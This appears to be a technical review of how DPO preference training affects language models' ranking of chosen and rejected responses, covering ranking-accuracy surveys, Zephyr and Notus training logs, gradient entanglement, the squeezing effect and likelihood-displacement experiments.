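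The ideal values are more doubtful. Chen and colleagues computed each one at betas of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum. A higher beta can only lower the ideal accuracy, so the median is the value at a beta of 1 and the minimum is the value at 10. At a beta of 10, even a unanimous vote shifts the difference in log probability between two responses by only 0.69, and a single token often contributes more than that. Zephyr's reference model puts 41.5% of these pairs in the right order by summed log probability, but the reported minimum is 90%. That would require the log probabilities of two whole responses to be within 0.69 of each other in almost half of all pairs, which is hard to believe.

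At a beta of 0.1, the same vote would shift a pair by 69, so an ideal accuracy well above 42% is plausible for DPO as people normally use it. Chen and colleagues put the shortfall at 19 to 59 percentage points, but its size is much less certain than the observed accuracies, which don't depend on the formula.

### Before and after DPO

The survey includes Zephyr before and after DPO, so we can see how much preference training changed its ranking accuracy. Each cell below gives that accuracy by per-token average, then by sum.

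| Dataset | GPT-2 | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test set | 49.9% / 46.0% | 49.5% / 46.2% | 50.9% / 46.5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 40.6% / 23.9% | 43.9% / 23.5% | 42.5% / 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | 50.2% / 40.2% | 54.5% / 41.5% | 54.3% / 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 81.5% / 65.9% | 94.3% / 78.9% | 95.1% / 79.6% |
| StackExchange Preferences (exact order) | 29.5% / 21.0% | 32.2% / 22.3% | 33.0% / 22.3% |
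| UltraFeedback (exact order of four) | 2.1% / 1.4% | 2.7% / 1.5% | 3.5% / 1.8% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points, even on UltraFeedback, which Hugging Face used to train Zephyr. The accuracies were already low before preference training. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses alone and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. This did not surprise them, because such training provides no information about how the chosen and rejected responses compare.

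The last two rows are on a different scale from the others because, when a prompt has more than two answers, the model gets credit only if it ranks all of them in the recorded order. With four answers there are 24 possible orders, so random guessing would be right 4.2% of the time. A score of 3.5% on UltraFeedback is therefore slightly below chance, whereas on pairs it would be far below the 50% expected from guessing.

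The survey's main result is that preference-tuned models mostly score below 60%, but the synthetic dataset is the big exception. Even GPT-2 scores 82% on it when likelihood is averaged per token. Models can evidently rank responses by likelihood when the rejected ones are easy to distinguish from the chosen ones by their text, so the low scores on other datasets partly reflect how similar the two responses are and how noisy the labels may be.

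### Length as a measurement artefact

Accuracies based on sums barely differ across the 14 models, ranging from 45.5% to 46.7% on the HH-RLHF test set and from 39.1% to 42.1% on AlpacaFarm. GPT-2 scores about the same as a modern chat model, so these accuracies probably don't mainly measure what a model has learned about good answers.

Length is a more likely explanation, since sums penalise long responses and the chosen response is usually the longer one. Chen and colleagues warn that this can lower the ranking accuracy. A model that always favoured the shorter response would have a ranking accuracy equal to the share of pairs in which the chosen response is shorter, which is the same for every model. The UltraFeedback scores based on sums are also consistent with this explanation. They are all between 1.2% and 1.8%, well below the 4.2% expected from random guessing, which would happen if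 the models tended to reverse GPT-4's order.

Dividing by length can also introduce a bias toward longer responses. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response have higher log probabilities than tokens near the beginning, so longer responses have higher averages. *LBR* (2026), which studies language models that recommend products by generating their titles, found that dividing by length can favour longer titles because these often contain more easily predicted tokens. In a DPO model, Meng and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.59 between response length and average log probability on held-out data, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that longer responses always had higher averages.

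Summing log-probabilities therefore counts against chosen responses, so Zephyr's 42% is likely too low as a measure of how well its likelihoods track quality. Averaging them probably favours chosen responses, so its 54% may be too high. The effect of averaging is less certain because Meng and colleagues' correlation is across a whole dataset and may not hold between two answers to the same prompt.

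A cleaner test would report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does this for reward models and notes that a model which always scored the longer response higher would get 100% on the first group, regardless of quality. Summed log probabilities favor shorter responses instead, so a model dominated by length would score close to 0% on the first group and close to 100% on the second. Chen and colleagues don't report this split, so it is unclear how many of their inverted pairs are due to length alone. In those pairs the model is still less likely to produce the chosen response word for word, but that isn't evidence that it rates the rejected response as better. Finding out whether models also learn to use length as a cue for reward requires different tests.

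### Rewards and likelihoods on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy but did not measure reward accuracy on the same examples. Meng and colleagues compared the two while developing their alternative loss, SimPO. They followed Zephyr's recipe, fine-tuning a base model on chat dialogues and then training it with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then compared how implicit reward and average log probability ordered the responses in the training pairs.

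The paper describes the result in two slightly different ways. In one passage, only about 50% of the training pairs meet the condition that a higher reward for the chosen response goes together with a higher likelihood. In another, almost half of the pairs with a positive reward margin are inverted. The denominators differ, but the two statements nearly agree if most training pairs have a positive margin, which DPO training aims for.

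This is the most direct evidence that a positive margin and an inverted pair commonly occur together. A positive margin was almost no help in predicting which response had the higher average log probability. Because Meng and colleagues used averages, the usual penalty on long responses can't explain the inversions. The model was trained on these same pairs, so the inversions aren't a failure to generalise either. Meng and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the model before DPO, so it is unclear how many of these pairs training moved closer to the right order.

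### The Zephyr training logs

Developers often publish final training metrics on a model's Hugging Face page, called its card. The card for the second Zephyr model, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, has a complete log ("beta" here is the version, not the constant in the loss). On the evaluation set, the final reward was −4.52 for chosen responses and −8.32 for rejected ones, a margin of 3.80. The mean log probabilities were −299.5 and −340.2, respectively.

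The card doesn't list the constant beta, but it can be calculated from the log. Between step 100 and the final evaluation, the chosen reward fell by 4.56 while the chosen log probability fell by 45.6, so beta must be 0.1. Dividing the final rewards by 0.1 shows that training lowered the log probability of chosen responses by 45 and that of rejected ones by 83. Subtracting these changes from the final log probabilities gives the reference model's values, which were about −254 for chosen responses and −257 for rejected ones.

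In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Why the chosen rewards are negative?*, GeneZC pointed out that a negative chosen reward means the trained model gives the chosen responses less probability than the reference model did, which seemed unreasonable. GeneZC interpreted the number correctly, and the drop in probability is the likelihood displacement that the DPO loss permits. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) describes lowering the rejected reward as the path of least resistance for gradient descent. It reports a similar pattern in its own DPO runs, where the chosen reward stopped growing in the later stages while the rejected reward fell sharply. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the same absolute change in probability has a larger effect on the logarithm when the probability is small, so the rejected response can come to dominate the loss even when training goes as intended.

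GeneZC guessed that the trained model concentrates on certain tokens while the reference model treats all tokens equally. The card reports only totals for whole responses, so it can't be used to test this guess. A gain on some tokens also would not explain why the total falls, unless the losses on other tokens were larger.

The log also shows when the fall happened:

| Point in training | Chosen reward | Margin | Training loss | Validation loss |
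|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 400 (lowest validation loss) | −0.02 | 1.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| End of first epoch (step 1,900) | −0.53 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| End of second epoch (step 3,800) | −1.87 | 2.38 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| End of third epoch (step 5,800) | −4.52 | 3.79 | 0.005 | 0.75 |

When the validation loss was at its lowest, the log probability of the chosen responses had fallen by only about 0.2. Nearly all of the displacement came later, as the model overfitted its training pairs. By the end, the validation loss was above its starting value of 0.69 even though 78% of the margins had the right sign, which suggests that some of the wrong ones were very large. The margin alone would have made progress look steady.

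According to Hugging Face, the overfitted model was the highest-ranked chat model of its size on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval when it came out. So a large drop in the probability of chosen responses doesn't have to ruin a model's answers, although the model card doesn't compare it with the checkpoint from step 400. The 78% may be imprecise, because every reward accuracy in this log is a multiple of 1/64. That would happen if the metric covered only 64 pairs, in which case each pair would be worth 1.6 points.

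### Cards with the means in the opposite order

In Zephyr's log, the chosen responses are more probable on average, both before and after training. Other model cards report the opposite order. *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, from the data-annotation company Argilla, describes a model trained from the same fine-tuned model as Zephyr beta, with the same recipe but different preference data. Argilla had noticed that some bad responses in UltraFeedback had top overall scores, so it picked the chosen responses by the average of several more specific ratings instead. This changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs.

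A revision of the Notus card on Hugging Face gives mean log probabilities of −334.3 for the chosen responses and −316.4 for the rejected ones, with a loss of 0.473. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, the mean loss can't be lower than the loss at the mean margin, so a loss of 0.473 requires a mean margin of at least 0.50.

If Argilla kept Zephyr's beta of 0.1 along with the rest of the recipe, the reference model must have favoured the rejected responses by at least 23 on average, and training narrowed the gap to 18. The starting model was the same as Zephyr's, so the difference in order must come from the texts. Argilla's chosen responses may be longer, though its card doesn't give their lengths.

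A more extreme example is a training log reproduced by AlphaNeural, a site that hosts copies of open models. After 40 steps, the margin was 1.28 and the reward accuracy 83%, but the average log-probability was −1,177 for the chosen responses and −794 for the rejected ones. The chosen reward was positive, at 3.31, so the chosen responses had become more probable than under the reference model, but they were still far less probable than the rejected ones. The gap of 383 almost certainly arose because the chosen responses were hundreds of tokens longer. In *Understand reward metrics*, a user asked whether Zephyr's reward trends or the different ones from their own smaller model were correct, but either can lower the loss.

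The table also includes two other runs. One is the first Zephyr model, alpha, whose metrics are on a copy of its model card at FriendliAI, a hosting company. The other is Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a lower-compute version of the Zephyr recipe that trains a small set of added weights for one epoch.

| Run | Chosen reward | Margin | Mean log probability, chosen | Mean log probability, rejected | Chosen response's mean lead |
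|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr alpha | −0.51 | 1.37 | −297.1 | −327.4 | 30.3 |
| Zephyr beta | −4.52 | 3.80 | −299.5 | −340.2 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr, added weights only | −0.86 | 0.66 | −336.2 | −404.3 | 68.1 |
| Notus | −3.53 | at least 0.50 | −334.3 | −316.4 | −17.9 |
| Run on AlphaNeural | 3.31 | 1.28 | −1,176.9 | −794.4 | −382.5 |

Margins from different runs aren't directly comparable because they are scaled by beta. The run with added weights has the smallest known margin, but the beta inferred from its log is 0.01. At that beta, its chosen responses gained 66 in log probability relative to the rejected ones, compared with 38 for Zephyr beta. *Limite 1B* (2026) also divides each response's reward by its number of tokens and sets beta to 5, on the grounds that a margin computed from summed log probabilities partly reflects length.

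None of these cards gives the number of inverted pairs, and very different numbers could produce the same mean. If the chosen response's log probability were 10 lower than the rejected one's in 58 of 100 pairs and 111 higher in the other 42, the mean difference would be 40.8, almost the same as for Zephyr beta, even though most pairs were inverted. If it were 10 higher in 90 pairs and 269 lower in the other 10, the mean would be −17.9, as for Notus, even though only a tenth of the pairs were inverted. Differences in log probability grow with length, so a few very long responses can dominate an average. Logging the ranking accuracy as well would take almost no extra computation, because the DPO loss already uses all four log probabilities.

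### Newer models

Both systematic measurements date from 2024 and concern small models, and the Zephyr cards are older. Comparable counts for chat models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest is in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which ranked pairs of legal answers by Ministral-8B's summed log probabilities. On one test set of 373 pairs, accuracy rose from 56.8% before DPO to 72.7% after it.

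That is a far larger gain than any in Chen and colleagues' survey, so DPO can improve the order of likelihoods in some settings. But the legal model's developers wanted it to score answers, and they trained it on pairs from the same collections as the test pairs. Zephyr and Tulu 2 are general chat models, and their preference training probably didn't use most of the survey's datasets. About 27% of the pairs in that test set were still inverted in the legal model.

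## Log probabilities tracked during training

Chen and colleagues trained models themselves and followed individual pairs to see which ones training corrected, left unchanged or made worse. A count of inverted pairs in a finished model doesn't show this. They used GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B (from a family of open research models) and Llama 2 7B, each with three random seeds, on the HH-RLHF preference data. Every model went through ordinary fine-tuning, which produced the reference model, and then DPO.

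### How many wrong orders training reverses

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs from the training set and sorted them into four groups by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly. In the one Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell and the reward margins grew steadily, except on pairs that went from correctly to incorrectly ranked. When the validation loss was at its lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only far past that point, when the model was already overfitting.

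In their survey, the base version of this Pythia model ranked 53% of HH-RLHF training pairs in the wrong order by summed log probability. If the reference model started from about the same level, correcting a tenth of those pairs would raise ranking accuracy by at most 5 points, and by less if other pairs went from right to wrong. DPO's very small effect on Zephyr's ranking accuracy is therefore unsurprising.

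A growing margin reverses the order of a pair only if the gap in the reference model was small enough. Chen and colleagues plotted each pair's loss against that gap and found that most pairs in the right order after training had been in the right order before it.

In one of the published pairs with the largest gaps, the user says they will check a VPN provider's reviews. The chosen response is a long paragraph about comparing VPN services, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." The reference model gave the rejected response a log probability 457.6 higher than the chosen one. Most of this gap must come from length, and it isn't obvious that the short reply is worse.

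This pair had a very large gap to close, and in at least one of three seeds, training moved it in the wrong direction. Its loss averaged 3.05 across the seeds, above the 0.69 at which every pair starts, so the margin must have been negative in at least one of them. The same is true of two other pairs with very large gaps, 423 and 419, whose losses were 2.2 and 0.95.

The printed examples need some caution, because in one of the pairs listed as easy, the text and the reported number probably don't belong together. The rejected response is a five-word question, and its log probability is given as 676 lower than the chosen response's. A model that guessed uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give each token a log probability of about −10.8, which comes to around −100 for the whole question.

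### A legal reward model that reversed many more

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* reports that Ministral-8B's ranking accuracy rose from 56.8% to 72.7% on 373 test pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, which tests whether models prefer answers that the supplied documents support. It counts as ranking accuracy because responses are scored by their summed log probabilities, without the reference model. On a second test set, LegalRewardBench, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 91.7%. That score also leaves out the reference model, but it is an average per token, so the two gains aren't on quite the same scale.

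The researchers attribute the gains to DPO optimising the quantity that their evaluation measures. This is only partly right, because the DPO margin also depends on the reference model and their score does not.

Their first result can be put on the same scale as Chen and colleagues' figure. Before DPO, 161 of the 373 pairs were in the wrong order, and afterwards 102 were. Training must have reversed at least 59 of the 161, or 37%, compared with under 10% in the Pythia run. The legal model also did this on pairs that it hadn't trained on, whereas Chen and colleagues looked at training pairs. The reported percentages imply these counts for each kind of pair:

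| What the pair tests | Pairs | Right order before DPO | Right order after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing when the documents lack the answer | 50 | 15 | 39 |
| Answering when the documents contain it | 43 | 32 | 40 |
| Completeness | 97 | 32 | 46 |
| Conciseness | 89 | 71 | 81 |
| Faithfulness to the documents | 94 | 62 | 65 |

The first row accounts for 24 of the 59 extra correct pairs. Before training, the model usually gave an unsupported answer a higher probability than a refusal. The training data included many pairs of the same kind, so learning to refuse when the documents don't contain the answer could correct many pairs at once. HH-RLHF has fewer such general patterns to learn, because its raters compared two chat answers on all sorts of subjects and often chose one for reasons that aren't obvious from the text. This is probably the main reason the results differ. Faithfulness,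 where the two responses may differ by only a single unsupported claim, barely improved.

Longer training explains less of it. In a comparison of settings on an earlier version of the training data, accuracy was 69.8% after one epoch and 73.7% after three, so most of the gain came in the first epoch. The researchers ran this comparison on the test set, which inflates their result slightly, but every setting they tried scored between 69.4% and 73.7%.

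The choice of model mattered more. With the same method, accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench rose by 13.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B, about 7 for Gemma 2-2B and Phi-4-mini, and only 3.5 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Ministral-8B gained the most among the models scored both before and after training.

Ministral-8B scored only 60.3% on ContextualJudgeBench and 58.3% on LegalRewardBench after fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, with the same data and settings. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that such training barely changes how models rank chosen and rejected responses. The rejected responses evidently provided most of the useful information.

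### Why the 91.7% is harder to interpret

LegalRewardBench consists mostly of pairs in which one response refuses and the other attempts an answer. In the original data, refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the paired answers about 90 to 100. To remove this imbalance, the researchers had the untrained Ministral-8B rewrite the shorter response in these pairs, in both the training and the test data. To produce new rejected responses, they instructed the model to ignore the documents and answer confidently. To produce new chosen responses, they asked it to refuse in two or three sentences and explain what further sources would help.

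Of the 156 test pairs, 138 concern whether to refuse, so a model could do well by learning to recognise the two styles of rewritten text without getting better at judging whether a document supports an answer. On the development and test pairs together, training on the original legal pairs raised accuracy from 59.3% to only 61.9%, while training on the rewritten ones raised it to 81.8%. The researchers conclude that differences in length had kept the model from learning much from the original pairs. That may be true, but learning the style of the rewrites would produce the same results.

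Better evidence comes from 500 yes-or-no questions on US housing law, where neither length nor rewriting should matter much. Before DPO, Ministral-8B gave "Yes" the higher score almost every time, so it was right on all the questions where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of those where it was no. After DPO, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. Training had reversed the order of the two answers on most of the "no" questions, but also on many of the "yes" questions. The average of the two rates rose from 50.2% to 67.4%. Short answers also make the order easier to reverse, because the gap between their scores is rarely large. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B gained only 2.6 points in overall accuracy on these questions, so not every model improves as much.

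The two studies suggest that DPO can reverse the ranking within many pairs when the same difference between good and bad answers recurs throughout the data. In general chat data, it mostly widens margins without changing the ranking.

### Chosen and rejected responses that move together

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on the TL;DR dataset, in which people chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. On held-out data, the average log probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries tended to rise and fall together from step to step, even while the gap between them grew. With DPO, both averages ended lower than they started, and the average for rejected summaries fell further.

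Likelihood displacement doesn't always occur. In another run by Yuan and colleagues, the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries both rose. The chosen one rose more, so the margin still grew, even though the model had become more likely to produce the rejected summaries. They consider this a danger in safety training, which is meant to make harmful responses less likely.

Whether a drop in the chosen response's probability is harmful depends on where the response came from. If an expert wrote it, or a stronger model produced it for a weaker one to imitate, its probability should rise or at least hold steady. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear what should happen when both responses are sampled from models still in training, as in the original summarisation work behind TL;DR. Their curves are good evidence that the log probabilities of chosen and rejected responses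 move together, but weaker evidence that this is harmful.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues found the same fall on the same dataset in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They mainly aimed to reproduce OpenAI's early RLHF results on summarisation, which used the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. For comparison, they also trained DPO models from Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size. The implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries generally fell. The chosen summaries had a median length of 32 tokens and the rejected ones 30, so unequal lengths are unlikely to explain the fall.

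Each DPO model was compared with an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. The rewards that the ordinary models assigned to chosen responses went up and down with no clear trend. This contrast with the DPO models means less than it may seem to, because the overall level of an ordinary reward model's scores is arbitrary, while the level of a DPO model's implicit reward is not.

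Huang and colleagues also report a "regression" in DPO's validation accuracy at all three sizes and across all four seeds. They mean that the DPO models were less accurate than the ordinary reward models, not that accuracy dropped during training. The reward models averaged 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, from the smallest size to the largest. Validation accuracy here is reward accuracy, so it doesn't show how many pairs were inverted. The validation set was also harder than the training set, with summaries from 241 pairings of sources instead of 47.

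They suggest several reasons for DPO's lower accuracy. One is that a reward model has a separate output for its score and can change it easily, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. This is plausible because, at their beta of 0.05, a margin of 1 requires a relative shift of 20 in log probability. If the whole shift came from a 30-token rejected summary, each token's probability would have to fall by about half. They also mention beta itself and the fact that a reward model's loss applies only at the last token of a response. They didn't test the explanations separately.

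### When the chosen response loses probability

Yuan and colleagues explain the joint movement with a short calculation. The gradient of a response's log probability is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how fast the log probability would rise if that parameter increased. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the chosen response and $g_l$ for that of the rejected one. A step of plain gradient descent on the DPO loss for one pair changes the parameters by

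$$C\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step follows the chosen response's gradient and goes against the rejected one's. For a small step, the change in any log probability is approximately its gradient multiplied entry by entry with the step and added up. This gives

$$\text{change in } \ell_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

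$$\text{change in } \ell_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

The squared norm $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $g_w$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses more probable. This is normal for two answers to the same prompt, which share a language, a topic and often many words. Pushing down the probability of the rejected response then also pushes down the probability of the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

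The chosen response loses probability when the inner product exceeds the squared norm of its gradient. Suppose the squared norms are 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 1.5. In units of $C$, the chosen log probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The chosen log probability falls by 2 less than the rejected one, so the margin grows and the loss falls. The table compares this with two other cases.

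| Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Chosen's gain on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 | +4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

In the last row, both responses become more probable. A fourth case, where the chosen response becomes less probable and the rejected one more probable, is impossible for a small step on a single pair. The change in the chosen response's log probability minus the change in the rejected one's is $C$ times the squared norm of $g_w - g_l$, which can't be negative.

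The inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients can't exceed the product of their norms, so if the norms are equal, the chosen response's log probability can't fall, however similar the gradients are. Displacement occurs only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one as well as similar to it. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer in practice, which fits the joint decline in their DPO runs.

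The weight $C$ does not affect the direction of the two changes, because it multiplies both equally. Lowering the learning rate or changing beta changes the size of a step, but not whether the chosen response's log probability falls. Beta can still matter over a whole run, because it affects how quickly each pair's weight shrinks.

Entanglement explains displacement better than it explains inversion, but it also makes inverted pairs harder to correct. If the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses had squared norms of 1 and 4 and were unrelated, the chosen response would gain 5 per step relative to the rejected one. With an inner product of 1.5, it gains only 2, so reversing the same gap would take two and a half times as many steps if nothing else changed.

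The calculation covers one pair and one small step. Real training averages the gradients of many pairs and uses optimisers that rescale each parameter's change. Although the loss for each pair always favours its own chosen response, a step that helps one pair can hurt another if their gradients point in different directions. This is one way a pair can move from the right order to the wrong one, as some did in Chen and colleagues' runs.

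### Why the rejected response can dominate

*Rethinking DPO* attributes the falling probability of chosen responses to the shape of the loss. It plots the loss for a pair in which the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected response 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability.

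Suppose the chosen response starts with probability 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. If the rejected response stays at 0.1, the chosen one can rise to at most 0.9, which increases its log probability by 0.81. Lowering the rejected response from 0.1 to 0.044 widens the difference in log probability by about the same amount, and its log probability can keep falling without limit. If the rejected probability falls to 0.001 while the chosen one halves to 0.2, the difference still grows by 3.9.

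Log probability cannot rise above 0, where the probability is 1. This ceiling matters for responses with probabilities like 0.4, but much less for whole paragraphs. A chosen response with a log probability of −120 could rise by 120 before reaching it. Since the loss depends only on differences in log probability, the asymmetry has to come from how easily the network can make each change.

*Rethinking DPO* also warns of unbounded updates, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains a factor of one over that probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. In an actual language model, most of this factor cancels. The network gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token's probability $p$ changes with its logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which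 is close to zero when $p$ is small. Multiplying this rate by $1/p$ leaves $1-p$, which is never more than 1.

A limited version of the argument still holds after this correction. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log probability with respect to the logits has an entry of $1-p$ for its own logit. The entry for each other logit is minus that other token's probability. With only two possible tokens, the squared norm of the gradient is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.9. For a token with a probability of 0.1, it is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is 81 times as large. Unlikely tokens therefore produce much longer gradients than likely ones. As DPO makes the rejected response less probable, its gradient tends to grow, and displacement requires a longer rejected gradient.

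The same reasoning applies to inverted pairs, where the rejected response starts out more probable than the chosen one. If the two responses have similar lengths, the chosen response should have the larger gradient at first. Its log probability may therefore rise early in training and fall only after the rejected response has become the less likely of the two. This prediction is based only on the gradients at the logits. The rest of the network can change the outcome, so the prediction would need testing on individual pairs.

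### The squeezing effect

In what Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland call the "squeezing effect," lowering the probability of an unlikely response makes the model's most likely response even more likely and nearly all others less likely. The softmax function is enough to produce this effect.

Suppose the next token in a text can be A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. D is the token in a rejected response, and training lowers its log probability with one gradient step of size 1 on the logits. D's logit falls by 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Every other logit rises by its token's probability, which is 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.10 for C, so the logits of tokens that were already likely rise more.

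Each new probability is the old one multiplied by $e$ raised to the change in its logit, then divided by the total of these products so that the new probabilities sum to one.

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.708 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.208 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.072 |
| D (pushed down) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.013 |

D's probability falls by about 0.04, but A's rises by 0.11. The other 0.07 or so comes from B and C, which this step did not target. Their logits rose, but they lost probability because A's logit rose more and only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Repeating the step would move more probability to A. If C were a token from a good answer, training against a bad answer would have reduced C's probability by more than a quarter.

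The effect depends on which token training pushes down. For a very small step, another token loses probability if its own probability plus that of the pushed token is less than the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. In the example, that sum is 0.435, so B and C lose probability, because their probabilities combined with the pushed token's are only 0.30 and 0.15. If training instead pushed down A, the most likely token, all three others would gain. Rejected responses that the model would rarely produce are therefore the most likely to cause squeezing. Preference datasets often contain such responses because other models or people wrote them.

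DPO also pushes up the chosen response, which can cancel the effect. If C is the chosen token and D the rejected one at the same position after identical text, the two updates cancel exactly for the other tokens, so C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and A's and B's stay the same. C's probability then rises from 0.10 to 0.24.

After the first difference between two responses, however, their tokens follow different text. Training pushes down the probability of each rejected token after the rejected text but pushes up the chosen tokens only after the chosen text, so squeezing can occur after the rejected text. Because the same parameters produce the probabilities in both places, some of the squeezing can carry over to the chosen response and to other answers the model might give. How much carries over depends on how similarly the network treats the two texts.

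## Controlled experiments with similar response pairs

Earlier papers had blamed displacement on long responses, on fitting many pairs at once, on models that were too small, or on the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Training on a single pair of one-word answers removes the first two causes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models this way, and the chosen word still lost a lot of probability at some point in every setting.

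Their paper introduced the term "likelihood displacement" and distinguished two kinds. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

### One prompt and one-word answers

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues used 1,000 statements about whether the ends justify the means, and asked whether each was something the model would say. They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on all of the prompts with one-word answers. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with a beta of 0.1. They repeated this with ten random choices of prompt and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

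| Model | Chosen / rejected | Largest drop in the chosen token's probability | Chosen token's change from start to step 100 | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | outside the top three gains in 7 of 8 runs | "Yes" at first, then other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | other spellings of "yes" |
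| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | other spellings of "no", and "yes" or "Yeah" in a few runs |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | outside the top three gains | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | other spellings of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" in one run each |

The biggest drop, in Llama-3-8B, was harmless because a user would hardly notice the difference. Nearly all of the probability that "Yes" lost went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which are separate tokens. By step 100, these spellings had gained a combined probability of 0.97.

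People usually cite the result for OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three largest gains in all eight stable runs. But by step 25, the variants " no" and " No", both with a leading space, had gained 0.90 and 0.09. The example shows that probability can move to the opposite answer, but a developer who trained for longer would have ended up with a model that answered no.

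Each drop in the table is the largest fall between any two training steps, so it can differ from the net change over training. In four of the six settings, the chosen token ended well above its starting probability. For example, the probability of OLMo-1B's "Yes" rose from about 0.09 to 0.96, then fell to 0.27. The paper formally defines displacement by comparing the model before and after training, so these four runs don't qualify. They still show that the chosen token's probability can fall while the loss keeps improving.

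The drops don't depend on the initial fine-tuning or on the logistic loss. They also occurred in models that skipped the fine-tuning and in models trained with IPO, though some of the IPO drops were very small. However, without the initial fine-tuning, probability no longer shifted towards "Yes" in OLMo-1B, but it still did in most Gemma-2B runs.

### How a step away from "Never" can lead to "Yes"

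A language model computes a vector, called the hidden embedding, from the prompt and the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding, so a token is likely when the two vectors point in roughly the same direction.

DPO changes both kinds of vector. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, a one-token chosen response could never lose probability, because the upward push on it would outweigh the squeezing effect. In their analysis, displacement on a single one-token pair must therefore come from changes in the hidden embedding.

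That change points in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Every token whose unembedding points the same way gains, whatever it means. Suppose that "Yes" lies at +1 along one direction, "No" at −1 and "Never", as a stronger "No", at −2. Suppose also that "No" and "Never" are the same in every other direction. Then "No" minus "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes". A step of size 1 changes each token's logit by its position:

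| Token | Position | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.15 | +1 | 0.575 |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.80 | −1 | 0.415 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.05 | −2 | 0.010 |

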